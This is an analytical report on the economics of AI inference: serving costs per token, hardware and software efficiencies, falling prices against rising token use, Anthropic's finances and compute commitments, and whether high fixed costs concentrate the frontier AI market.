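Raising the speed from 64 to 111 tokens a second increases the cost on GB300 by about two-thirds. Raising it from 111 to 157 multiplies the cost by six, as the number of simultaneous requests drops from about 615 to about 31. The newer GB300 is cheaper only at the highest speed, so a host whose customers accept slower responses has little reason to pay more for it. SemiAnalysis warns that some of the tested setups use separate chips for reading prompts and writing responses, and that the costs of these setups are not directly comparable with the rest.

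Speed also has a limit, however much the customer pays. Chips that share a model have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, could reach at most 189 tokens a second on H100s, using 24 of them. A more economical setup uses seven and reaches 107. As a rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model with four times as many parameters runs about half as fast if it uses all of them for every token.

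Results from MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, are consistent with this. In the April 2026 round, Nvidia ran DeepSeek-R1 on 288 GPUs. The system produced 2.49 million tokens a second when it could process requests in any order and 1.56 million when it had to meet response-time limits, according to StorageReview. The limits therefore reduced output by 38%. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* cautions that results from different chipmakers are only partly comparable, but both of these runs used the same hardware.

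Benchmark costs are far below what customers pay. DeepInfra charges $1.30 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or $1.44 per million for the benchmark's mix of the two. That is more than ten times the benchmark's cost at 111 tokens a second. Some of the difference is profit, but the benchmark also assumes fully loaded machines, a hyperscaler's price for chips, and 4-bit arithmetic, whereas DeepInfra uses 8-bit. At 20% utilisation, the 10.7 cents in the table would rise to 54 cents.

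### Getting more out of the same machine

Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic, but it saves less memory reading when requests are batched, because different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of b requests uses, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/32)^b of the experts, which is 3% for a single user but 87% for a batch of 64.

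Sparse models work best with very large batches. Erdil estimates that an efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, would cost $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, would cost $1.31 per million at 61 tokens a second. But the DeepSeek-V3 setup needs 54 GPUs and a batch of 247, compared with 8 GPUs and a batch of 58 for Llama, and a small host may not have enough customers to fill the larger batch.

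Low-precision arithmetic gives a more general saving. Storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 leaves less data to read from memory. In Erdil's model, the cost of Llama 3 70B falls from $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits to $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, and the answers also arrive faster. But rounding the parameters can make the answers worse, so hosts offering the same open-weight model at different prices may also differ in the quality of their answers.

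Hosts can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single step. If the draft is four tokens long and the large model accepts 80% of the proposals, each step produces about three tokens instead of one. The acceptance rule preserves the large model's output probabilities exactly, so quality doesn't suffer. Epoch AI estimates that the technique raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

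Caching across requests saves the most when customers send the same text repeatedly. An agent resends its instructions and the whole history of the task at every step, but a host that has kept the key-value cache from the previous step only has to process the new text. In DeepSeek's 2025 figures, 56% of input tokens came from a cache. The company charged 75% less for these tokens than for uncached input, and DeepInfra's discount for cached input is now 92%.

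Caching has a large effect on cost. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* replays real coding-agent sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache. The cost on GB300 is $0.009 per million tokens at 70 tokens a second, about a seventh of the cost at a similar speed in the test with no reuse. The sessions differ in other ways too, so caching may not explain the whole difference. To get the saving, a host has to send each conversation back to the machines that hold its cache, or move the cache quickly between machines. SemiAnalysis describes this as a problem for the whole system rather than for the individual chip.

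The evidence on custom chips is weaker. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning Google's seventh-generation TPU at $1.03 an hour and OpenAI's Jalapeno at $1.47, against $2.31 for a GB300 chip. At those prices the TPU is cheaper if it does at least 45% as much work as the GB300, but hourly costs don't measure how much work a chip does. Any saving goes first to the company that owns the design, and Google can charge renters much more than its TPUs cost to own. In a test by Artificial Analysis, an older TPU cost $5.13 per million tokens at rental prices, against $1.06 for an H100, according to Aigazine.

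Some custom chips are better at speed than at cost. Groq's chips can read up to 80 terabytes a second from memory, about 24 times as much as an H100, and Erdil found that they produced tokens two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based service in 2024. But each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them.

Nvidia's chips are improving too. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) tested early samples of Vera Rubin and found that it gives five times as much performance per dollar as GB200 on DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia claims a token cost up to 35 times lower than on GB300, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. The two figures use different baselines and workloads, and Nvidia's is a best case, so a factor of five is the better guide for now.

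Software can affect the cost of a request as much as the chip does. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that serving performance for DeepSeek V4 improved a hundredfold in its first 26 days. Most of that gain probably reflects how badly new models run before engineers tune the software. But established models also get cheaper to run, and the November results in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* show some costs falling by more than half on the same chips within two months. Published costs per token, including those above, therefore go out of date quickly.

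### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI measured this by finding the cheapest model at each later date that could match an older model's score on a test. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million tokens. Across six tests, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For GPT-4's score on the science questions, the factor was 40 per year.

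Those estimates end in early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which write long passages of working before they answer. They compare prices per token, so they miss the cost of using more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate, with costs falling very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the total cost fell by less than the token count did, a factor of three in eight months, or about five times a year.

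The newer estimate is more useful because it counts the whole cost of reaching a score. It still relies on benchmarks, and developers can train small models to do well on those without making them equally good at other work. The rate of decline also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by Erol and colleagues that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

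Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023. Most of the rest must come from smaller models that match older large ones, shorter reasoning, better serving software and price competition.

Customers who always want the best model benefit much less from falling prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These are declines of 47% and 36% a year, compared with 80% to 90% for a fixed level of ability. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that list prices for flagship models fell but have recently risen again.

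Reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task. When Artificial Analysis ran the same seven tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o used 5.5 million tokens and the reasoning model o1 used 44 million, according to Hexaware's *The Rate Card Stopped Predicting the Bill*. The tests cost $109 on GPT-4o and $2,767 on o1, which also had a higher price per token. Nvidia, citing data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, says agents can use about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

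An agent's input cost grows faster than its number of steps, because each step sends the model all the earlier text again. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the model has received 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. At DeepInfra's prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that input would cost $3.32 without caching. With caching, it would cost about 38 cents, because the host charges full price for the 100,000 new tokens and $0.10 per million for the other 2.45 million.

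A customer's bill is the number of tasks, times the tokens per task, times the price per token. If the price per token falls by 80%, but the customer replaces chat requests with agents that use 15 times as many tokens, each task costs three times as much. If the agents are useful enough that the customer also runs twice as many tasks, the bill is six times as high. The customer may still get a better deal, since an agent can do work that a single answer can't.

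Total use is growing at about this pace. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, as has the estimated total for all providers. Spending on compute is rising too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that it is growing fourfold a year, though this includes research as well as serving customers.

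Demand on this scale could exceed what the hardware can supply, which would push prices up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, much more slowly than token use. But its estimates of current capacity on Nvidia's newest chips ranged from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending mainly on prompt length, and its estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion. A shortage is most likely for agents with long contexts, because capacity for that work is at the bottom of the range. However, that capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. By November it estimated the past year's growth at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

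### How much compute goes to inference?

No one has a reliable worldwide figure for how AI spending divides between training and inference, and published estimates disagree because they measure different things. The research firm Futurum put inference at 59% of spending on AI platform infrastructure in April 2026, up from 26% four years earlier, with training making up the other 41%. But the market Futurum describes is worth only about $39 billion a year, so its estimate leaves out most of the capacity that labs and hyperscalers run for themselves.

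Counting servers gives the opposite result. The market research firm TrendForce expects training servers to make up 55% of AI server shipments in 2026, according to AI Prompt Packs' *AI Inference Compute Surges 122% in 2026*. But shipments show only what buyers order in one year, and many servers can do both training and inference. DeepSeek, for example, switched its machines from one to the other every night.

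The estimates for individual labs are better, and they suggest that inference takes a lower share, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026. These labs aren't typical, because they do much more research than most companies that use AI. They also use a limited part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025.

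Research and inference for users are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks, and the model has to produce huge numbers of trial answers. The accelerators do the same work as they would for a paying customer, but labs count it as research. A reasonable guess is that inference for users takes about half of the world's AI compute, and half or less at the independent frontier labs.

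## Do AI labs earn enough to cover their computing bills?

Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its entire compute bill, including compute for research. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute. It is less certain whether Anthropic can pay for the compute it has promised to buy, because the payments rise steeply from 2027 and most of its customers can leave at short notice. OpenAI has not published accounts, but its reported plans include much higher training costs than Anthropic's.

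### Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, twice its revenue of $1.16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year later, this spending had nearly quadrupled to $8.95 billion, but revenue had grown 14-fold to $16.29 billion, so the spending was 55% of revenue.

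*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its revenue grew faster than the cost of the computing capacity it had ordered in advance. New customers add revenue at almost no extra cost until that capacity is full.

A lab that needs more capacity quickly may have to pay more for it. On 2 November Anthropic added third-quarter results to its prospectus, which included $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

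The table shows the three quarters of 2026 in billions of dollars. The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and the second-quarter ratio of 2.08 in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | +0.97 |
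| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | −0.57 |

Anthropic would have had to spend $8.15 billion on compute in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did, to keep the ratio at 2.08. If short-term capacity costs about 50% more than long-term capacity, that premium would explain the whole fall in the ratio. Price cuts and discounts had a smaller effect. They cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, the ratio would have been about 1.78.

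The operating loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor measure of whether it can pay its bills. About $94 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, these instruments became more valuable, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months.

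### What does it cost Anthropic to serve its customers?

Revenue divided by compute costs is easy to confuse with gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Those direct costs include customer support and the compute used to answer paid requests, but not research.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $100 million and spends $20 million on compute for customers, $5 million on other direct costs and $30 million on compute for research. Its revenue is twice its compute bill, and its gross margin is 75%. If it doubles its research compute, the ratio of revenue to compute spending falls to 1.25, but the gross margin stays at 75%. A lower ratio can therefore mean that serving customers has become less profitable, or only that the lab is doing more research.

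Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. These press figures add up to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's filed total for compute and infrastructure is $8.95 billion.

The research figure alone exceeds the filed total, so it must be wrong or measure something else. It may be Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries, but that is a guess. The serving figure is more plausible. It is 27% of the filed total, in line with Downing's estimate of less than a third, and would leave about $6.5 billion for research, though the exact split remains uncertain.

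Anthropic's revenue exceeded the compute cost of serving customers, however its compute bill was split between serving and research. If serving customers took a third of the bill, it cost about $3 billion, or 18% of revenue. If it took half, it cost 27% of revenue. Even if it took the whole bill, 45% of revenue would have been left over. Other direct costs, such as the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales, reduce the margin, but they would have to be very large to make serving customers unprofitable.

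Epoch AI, using figures reported by The Information, put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40%, with about $2.7 billion of inference costs on $4.5 billion of revenue. Anthropic also spent $4.1 billion on training that year.

Anthropic probably couldn't stop doing research and rely on its existing models for long. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Research compute is therefore closer to a running cost than to an investment that Anthropic can postpone in a bad year. This makes comparing revenue with the whole compute bill a stricter and more useful test than gross margin.

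### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic buys most of its compute under take-or-pay commitments, which require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, it must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, with some exceptions. Zinner found that it can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach of contract and doesn't fix it, so weak demand for Claude isn't grounds for cancelling. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

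Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are more flexible. They run into 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic can therefore avoid most of the cost, though SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity when Anthropic needs it.

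Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments, and many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June but less than it earned in the third quarter alone. It is trying to increase this by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

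A few large customers could noticeably reduce Anthropic's revenue by leaving, because the top five supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Some smaller customers have already switched. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

So far, customers' freedom to change their spending has mostly worked in Anthropic's favour. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were paying about nine times what they had paid a year earlier. But customers who can increase their spending this quickly without signing anything can also cut it quickly, and nobody has yet seen how they behave when budgets are tight.

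### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to almost $900 billion. They mostly differ in which contracts they count and when.

| Total | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment |
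| Up to $750 billion | Kahn and Parekh | Cloud contracts and chip leases; the draft prospectus also included up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz and Parekh | The compute commitments in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amended prospectus | All purchases and leases, including those signed after September and those yet to begin |

Most of the $475 billion is for contracts with four suppliers. The October prospectus listed minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together with the SpaceX contracts, these add up to $389.9 billion. Kahn calls the total a minimum, but the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic can pay less by cancelling.

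Leased chips explain most of the next increase. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* puts Anthropic's leases of Google-designed TPUs through Broadcom at about $161 billion, which would raise the total from $475 billion to $636 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a similar total of $630 billion and adds that 70% of it cannot be cancelled.

In October, Anthropic also expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, depending on how much its suppliers deliver. This brings the total to between $761 billion and $786 billion, which probably explains most of the difference between Tully's figure and the roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Parekh's earlier post on the draft prospectus gives a total of $750 billion, with up to $150 billion not yet agreed.

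The $895.4 billion figure is the best available because it is Anthropic's own and the most recent. It includes a higher minimum for Google, now $121.3 billion, and contracts that the press totals left out. It excludes compute deals without a fixed price, for which Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Those deals could bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

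Anthropic may not pay the full $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it is for deals that Anthropic or the supplier can end, or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The other $681.6 billion is a better estimate of what Anthropic can't easily avoid paying.

The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. The remaining $377.7 billion is due over the three and a quarter years from October 2027, an average of about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute was equivalent to $39 billion a year.

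### What if revenue fell by 30%?

If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 30% lower, at $11.9 billion, with the same $9.9 billion of compute, its revenue per dollar of compute would have dropped from 1.72 to 1.20. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out share-based pay and donations, would have gone from $2.5 billion to a loss of about $2.6 billion.

If Anthropic had let all $5.0 billion of its short-term computing contracts lapse, it would have made an adjusted profit of about $2.4 billion despite the lower revenue, but it would have had much less capacity for research. Short-term compute is expensive, but it lets Anthropic reduce its spending if demand falls. Anthropic plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, which will improve its margins as long as demand stays strong but make its computing bill harder to cut in a downturn.

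The same fall in revenue would do more damage later, because the fixed payments will be larger. The next table shows annual figures in billions of dollars, assuming that revenue stays flat after the initial change, that other costs continue at the third-quarter rate and that Anthropic doesn't cancel anything.

| | Revenue at third-quarter rate | Revenue 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.8 | 47.5 |
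| Other costs | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Compute payments, year to September 2027 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Shortfall in that year | 20.5 | 40.8 |
| Average compute payments, October 2027 to 2030 | 116.2 | 116.2 |
| Average yearly shortfall in that period | 66.9 | 87.2 |

Anthropic would be short of money even if its revenue did not fall, because it has ordered enough compute for a much larger business than it has today. But it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then offered about 801 million new shares (Anthropic, 2026). The final price was $83 per share (Scripps News, 2026), so the sale raised roughly $66.5 billion before fees if the number of shares stayed the same.

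With about $198 billion in total, Anthropic could cover the shortfalls in the 30% case until around the middle of 2029. Cancelling the SpaceX contracts would make the money last longer, because they cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity. The calculation is rough, partly because some of the contracted payments may be for equipment or deposits that Anthropic would record as expenses later. But it suggests that a fall in revenue would take years to bankrupt Anthropic, leaving the company time to renegotiate or raise more money.

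Raising money would be harder in those conditions. For example, Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, but it can defer funding that is tied to revenue targets. Anthropic has met those targets in the past, but it would be most likely to miss them when it needed the money.

### What is known about OpenAI?

OpenAI is harder to judge because it has filed no public accounts. Parekh reports that the company now expects to go public in 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, figures for its revenue, compute spending and margins come from its own statements, press reports of leaked documents and outside estimates, none of which is directly comparable with Anthropic's filed figures.

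OpenAI's training costs are projected to reach $121 billion in 2028, about four times Anthropic's expected peak, according to documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal and relayed in a May investment memo by Galileo Research (2026). Such projections can go out of date quickly. In the same documents, Anthropic was expected to become profitable in 2028 or 2029, but it reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

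OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, so OpenAI's capacity would cost about $16 billion a year, or closer to $13 billion if the 1.9 gigawatts also includes power for cooling and the building. OpenAI rents nearly all of this capacity, so its spending also includes its suppliers' profit.

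OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If that growth continued, OpenAI would be spending at least $40 billion a year by the end of 2026, about as much as Anthropic or somewhat more.

There is less evidence on margins. Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that both labs earned lower gross margins than they had planned. OpenAI's margins are probably lower than Anthropic's, though it is not known by how much, because most of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users don't pay and every answer they get uses compute. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements to earn revenue from these users.

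### Can growth pay the bill?

Optimists about Anthropic point out that it already makes money on its customers and has hardly touched its savings. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The optimists see its large commitments as a sensible response to demand. Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter and the shortage hurt it badly, so ordering too little compute is also a risk.

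Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, agrees about the present but argues that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. The contracts support this. Anthropic needs about $135 billion of annual revenue, twice its third-quarter rate, to cover compute payments of $116 billion a year and its other costs at today's level. It would need $200 billion to $242 billion to earn $1.72 to $2.08 for each dollar of compute, as it has in recent quarters.

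The requirement for the next year is easier to meet. Anthropic's compute payments and other costs would total about $88 billion, which revenue would cover if it grew by 11% a quarter. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose by 23% in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Growth could therefore halve again and revenue would still roughly cover 2027's compute, as long as Anthropic kept its other costs under control.

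Results in the years after that depend on prices and demand, which can't be predicted from today's accounts. Competitors are cutting prices, and Williams thinks demand for Anthropic's coding products may be close to saturation. If prices fall, Anthropic has to sell many more tokens to earn the same revenue, while the minimum payments in its contracts stay the same. Cheaper inference lets Anthropic serve more customers with its existing capacity but doesn't reduce what it owes for that capacity.

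Anthropic could pay all its computing bills and still disappoint the people who bought its shares, because investors need even more growth than suppliers do. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) noted that Anthropic had not yet generated any free cash flow over its lifetime. Its operations now bring in cash, but the share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

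## Do high costs leave room for only a few firms?

High fixed costs limit how many firms can develop frontier models, but so far they have left room for several. Entry is much easier behind the frontier, where dozens of companies develop models and dozens host them. The most concentrated markets are those for chips and for the huge blocks of computing capacity that frontier labs need.

### How an entry cost limits the number of firms

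The standard argument uses the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce and total output sets the price. Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the most any customer would pay, and b is how much the price falls for each extra unit. Every firm pays F to enter the market and then c for each unit it makes.

A firm that produces q earns (P − c)q before the entry cost. It does best when a − c − bQ − bq = 0. If n identical firms enter, Q equals nq, and so

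q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

The price is then c + (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying each firm's output by its margin gives a profit of (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) before the entry cost. Firms keep entering until that profit is down to F, which happens when

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

The table uses a − c = 100 and b = 1 for the original number of customers. With four times as many customers, b is 0.25, because each extra unit lowers the price by a quarter as much.

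| Number of customers | Entry cost F | Firms | Margin per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| Original | 400 | 4 | 20 |
| Four times as many | 400 | 9 | 10 |
| Four times as many | 1,600 | 4 | 20 |

Quadrupling the entry cost cuts the number of firms from nine to four and doubles the margin that customers pay. If the market then grows to four times its size, it has room for nine firms again if the entry cost stays at 400, but only four if it rises to 1,600. Whether AI has room for more firms therefore depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of competing in it.

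The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete on price. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001) applies a similar model to telephone and broadcasting markets. It compares Cournot competition with Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. This can happen with only two firms, and neither then recovers any of its entry cost. A company that expects this won't enter against an established rival, so intense price competition can leave a market with a single firm. Low prices in a young market may be a sign that some of its firms will fail.

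Duvall and Ford add that firms that must build capacity before setting prices can end up with the Cournot result, unless they build too much. This fits AI labs quite well. A lab that is short of compute, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026, gains little by undercutting its rivals because it can't serve the extra customers. A glut of compute would make price wars more likely and leave fewer firms in the market.

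### When competition raises the entry cost

The Cournot model takes the entry cost as given. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), examined what happens when firms choose it. In some industries technology largely fixes the cost, for example as the price of the smallest efficient factory, while in others firms decide how much to spend on research or advertising to make customers prefer their product. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost, endogenous because competition determines it and sunk because a firm that leaves the market can't get the money back.

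In a market like frontier AI, the number of firms stays small even as demand grows. A better product earns more when there are more customers to buy it, so the leading firms spend more on research. Their rivals have to match that spending or lose customers, so the cost of entry rises with the market.

Duvall and Ford's model implies that if customers spend a total of S, the market supports √(S/F) Cournot firms, where F is each firm's fixed cost. Suppose this cost is spending on quality, and competition pushes it up to 4% of S. The market then supports √(1/0.04) = 5 firms, whether it is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. Each firm has a fifth of the market and spends 20% of its revenue on quality.

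Anthropic spent roughly 40% of its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2026. If every lab permanently spent that share, the same model would leave room for only two or three labs. But Anthropic is spending for the larger market it expects, so the share may fall as its revenue grows.

Evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared the lowest levels of concentration found in each type of market. Where technology fixed the entry cost, these minimums were lower and fell faster as the market grew. The theory gives only a minimum level of concentration, so it can't predict exactly how many labs will survive.

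Frontier AI has the main features of a market with endogenous sunk costs. A lab that stopped trying to beat its rivals could train a model as good as last year's for much less money, but it would probably lose most of its customers, given that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old.

### The case for natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, set out the first full argument that frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Their case begins with economies of scale. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, while each answer cost very little. If training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent, a lab's average cost per answer falls from 11 cents at a billion answers to 1.1 cents at 100 billion. Vipra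 and Korinek note that a single producer would be most efficient, because several labs training similar models duplicate work. However, that producer could then charge what it liked.

AI models also have economies of scope, since one model can plan holidays and check computer code with only minor changes. A company with a good general model can therefore enter a new line of business more cheaply than a specialist starting from nothing. Vipra and Korinek think network effects are weaker than on social media, because ChatGPT does not become much more useful to one person when others join. But conversations with users do provide some training data.

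Newcomers also need accelerators, data and researchers, all of which are in short supply. Most of the researchers already work for the leading labs. Labs used to publish their methods, but by 2023 OpenAI and Google were keeping even the size of their best models secret.

Vertical integration can raise the entry cost further. Google trains models on its own chips and puts them into Gmail and its office software. Microsoft puts models into Office, and in 2023 it was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A newcomer may therefore have to compete at several layers of supply at once, or buy what it needs from a rival. Integration can also have benefits, because a company that owns two layers doesn't have to add a profit margin at each.

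Vipra and Korinek predicted that a few firms would dominate the most advanced models and that competition among less advanced models would be intense.

### What has happened since 2023

The frontier became more crowded within a year. A revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that 16 labs had overtaken the original GPT-4. The leaders were also closely matched. In blind comparisons on real requests, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in less than 20 months.

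Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market, but few newcomers have as much money as Musk.

Korinek and Vipra were still worried about the future because training costs were rising so quickly. They cite estimates that spending on compute to train frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. The compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. At the same rate of growth, the compute for a frontier model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. As this cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer labs. But the market is also growing quickly, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it would grow faster than the cost.

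Some smaller labs had already given up. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that rising costs played an important part in all three deals.

They also describe a feedback loop in which a lab with better models uses them to develop the next ones faster. AI was already writing more than a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024. If the effect is strong enough, a small lead could grow until no rival can catch up. This feedback loop is the most serious reason to doubt that today's competition will last, because it doesn't depend on customers or prices.

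Judging by the models on sale, no lab has so far kept a clear lead for long. The OECD tracks this with a measure called the AI Economic Frontier, introduced in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025). Each month it finds the language model available through the cloud with the lowest price per token at each level of quality. Quality is a weighted average of benchmark results, including scores for undergraduate-level questions, graduate-level questions and users' preferences.

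A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good for less money. For example, a model that scores 90 and costs $10 per million tokens can be on the frontier, and so can one that scores 60 and costs 50 cents. A model that scores 55 and costs $1 can't, because the 50-cent model is better and cheaper.

The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in the three years to 2026, and a developer usually stays there for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%.

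This is good evidence that customers have more choice, but it doesn't mean that eight labs make models of the highest quality. A company can reach the frontier with a cheap model of modest ability, however few customers it has. The measure also leaves out models that labs haven't put on sale. The OECD itself still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

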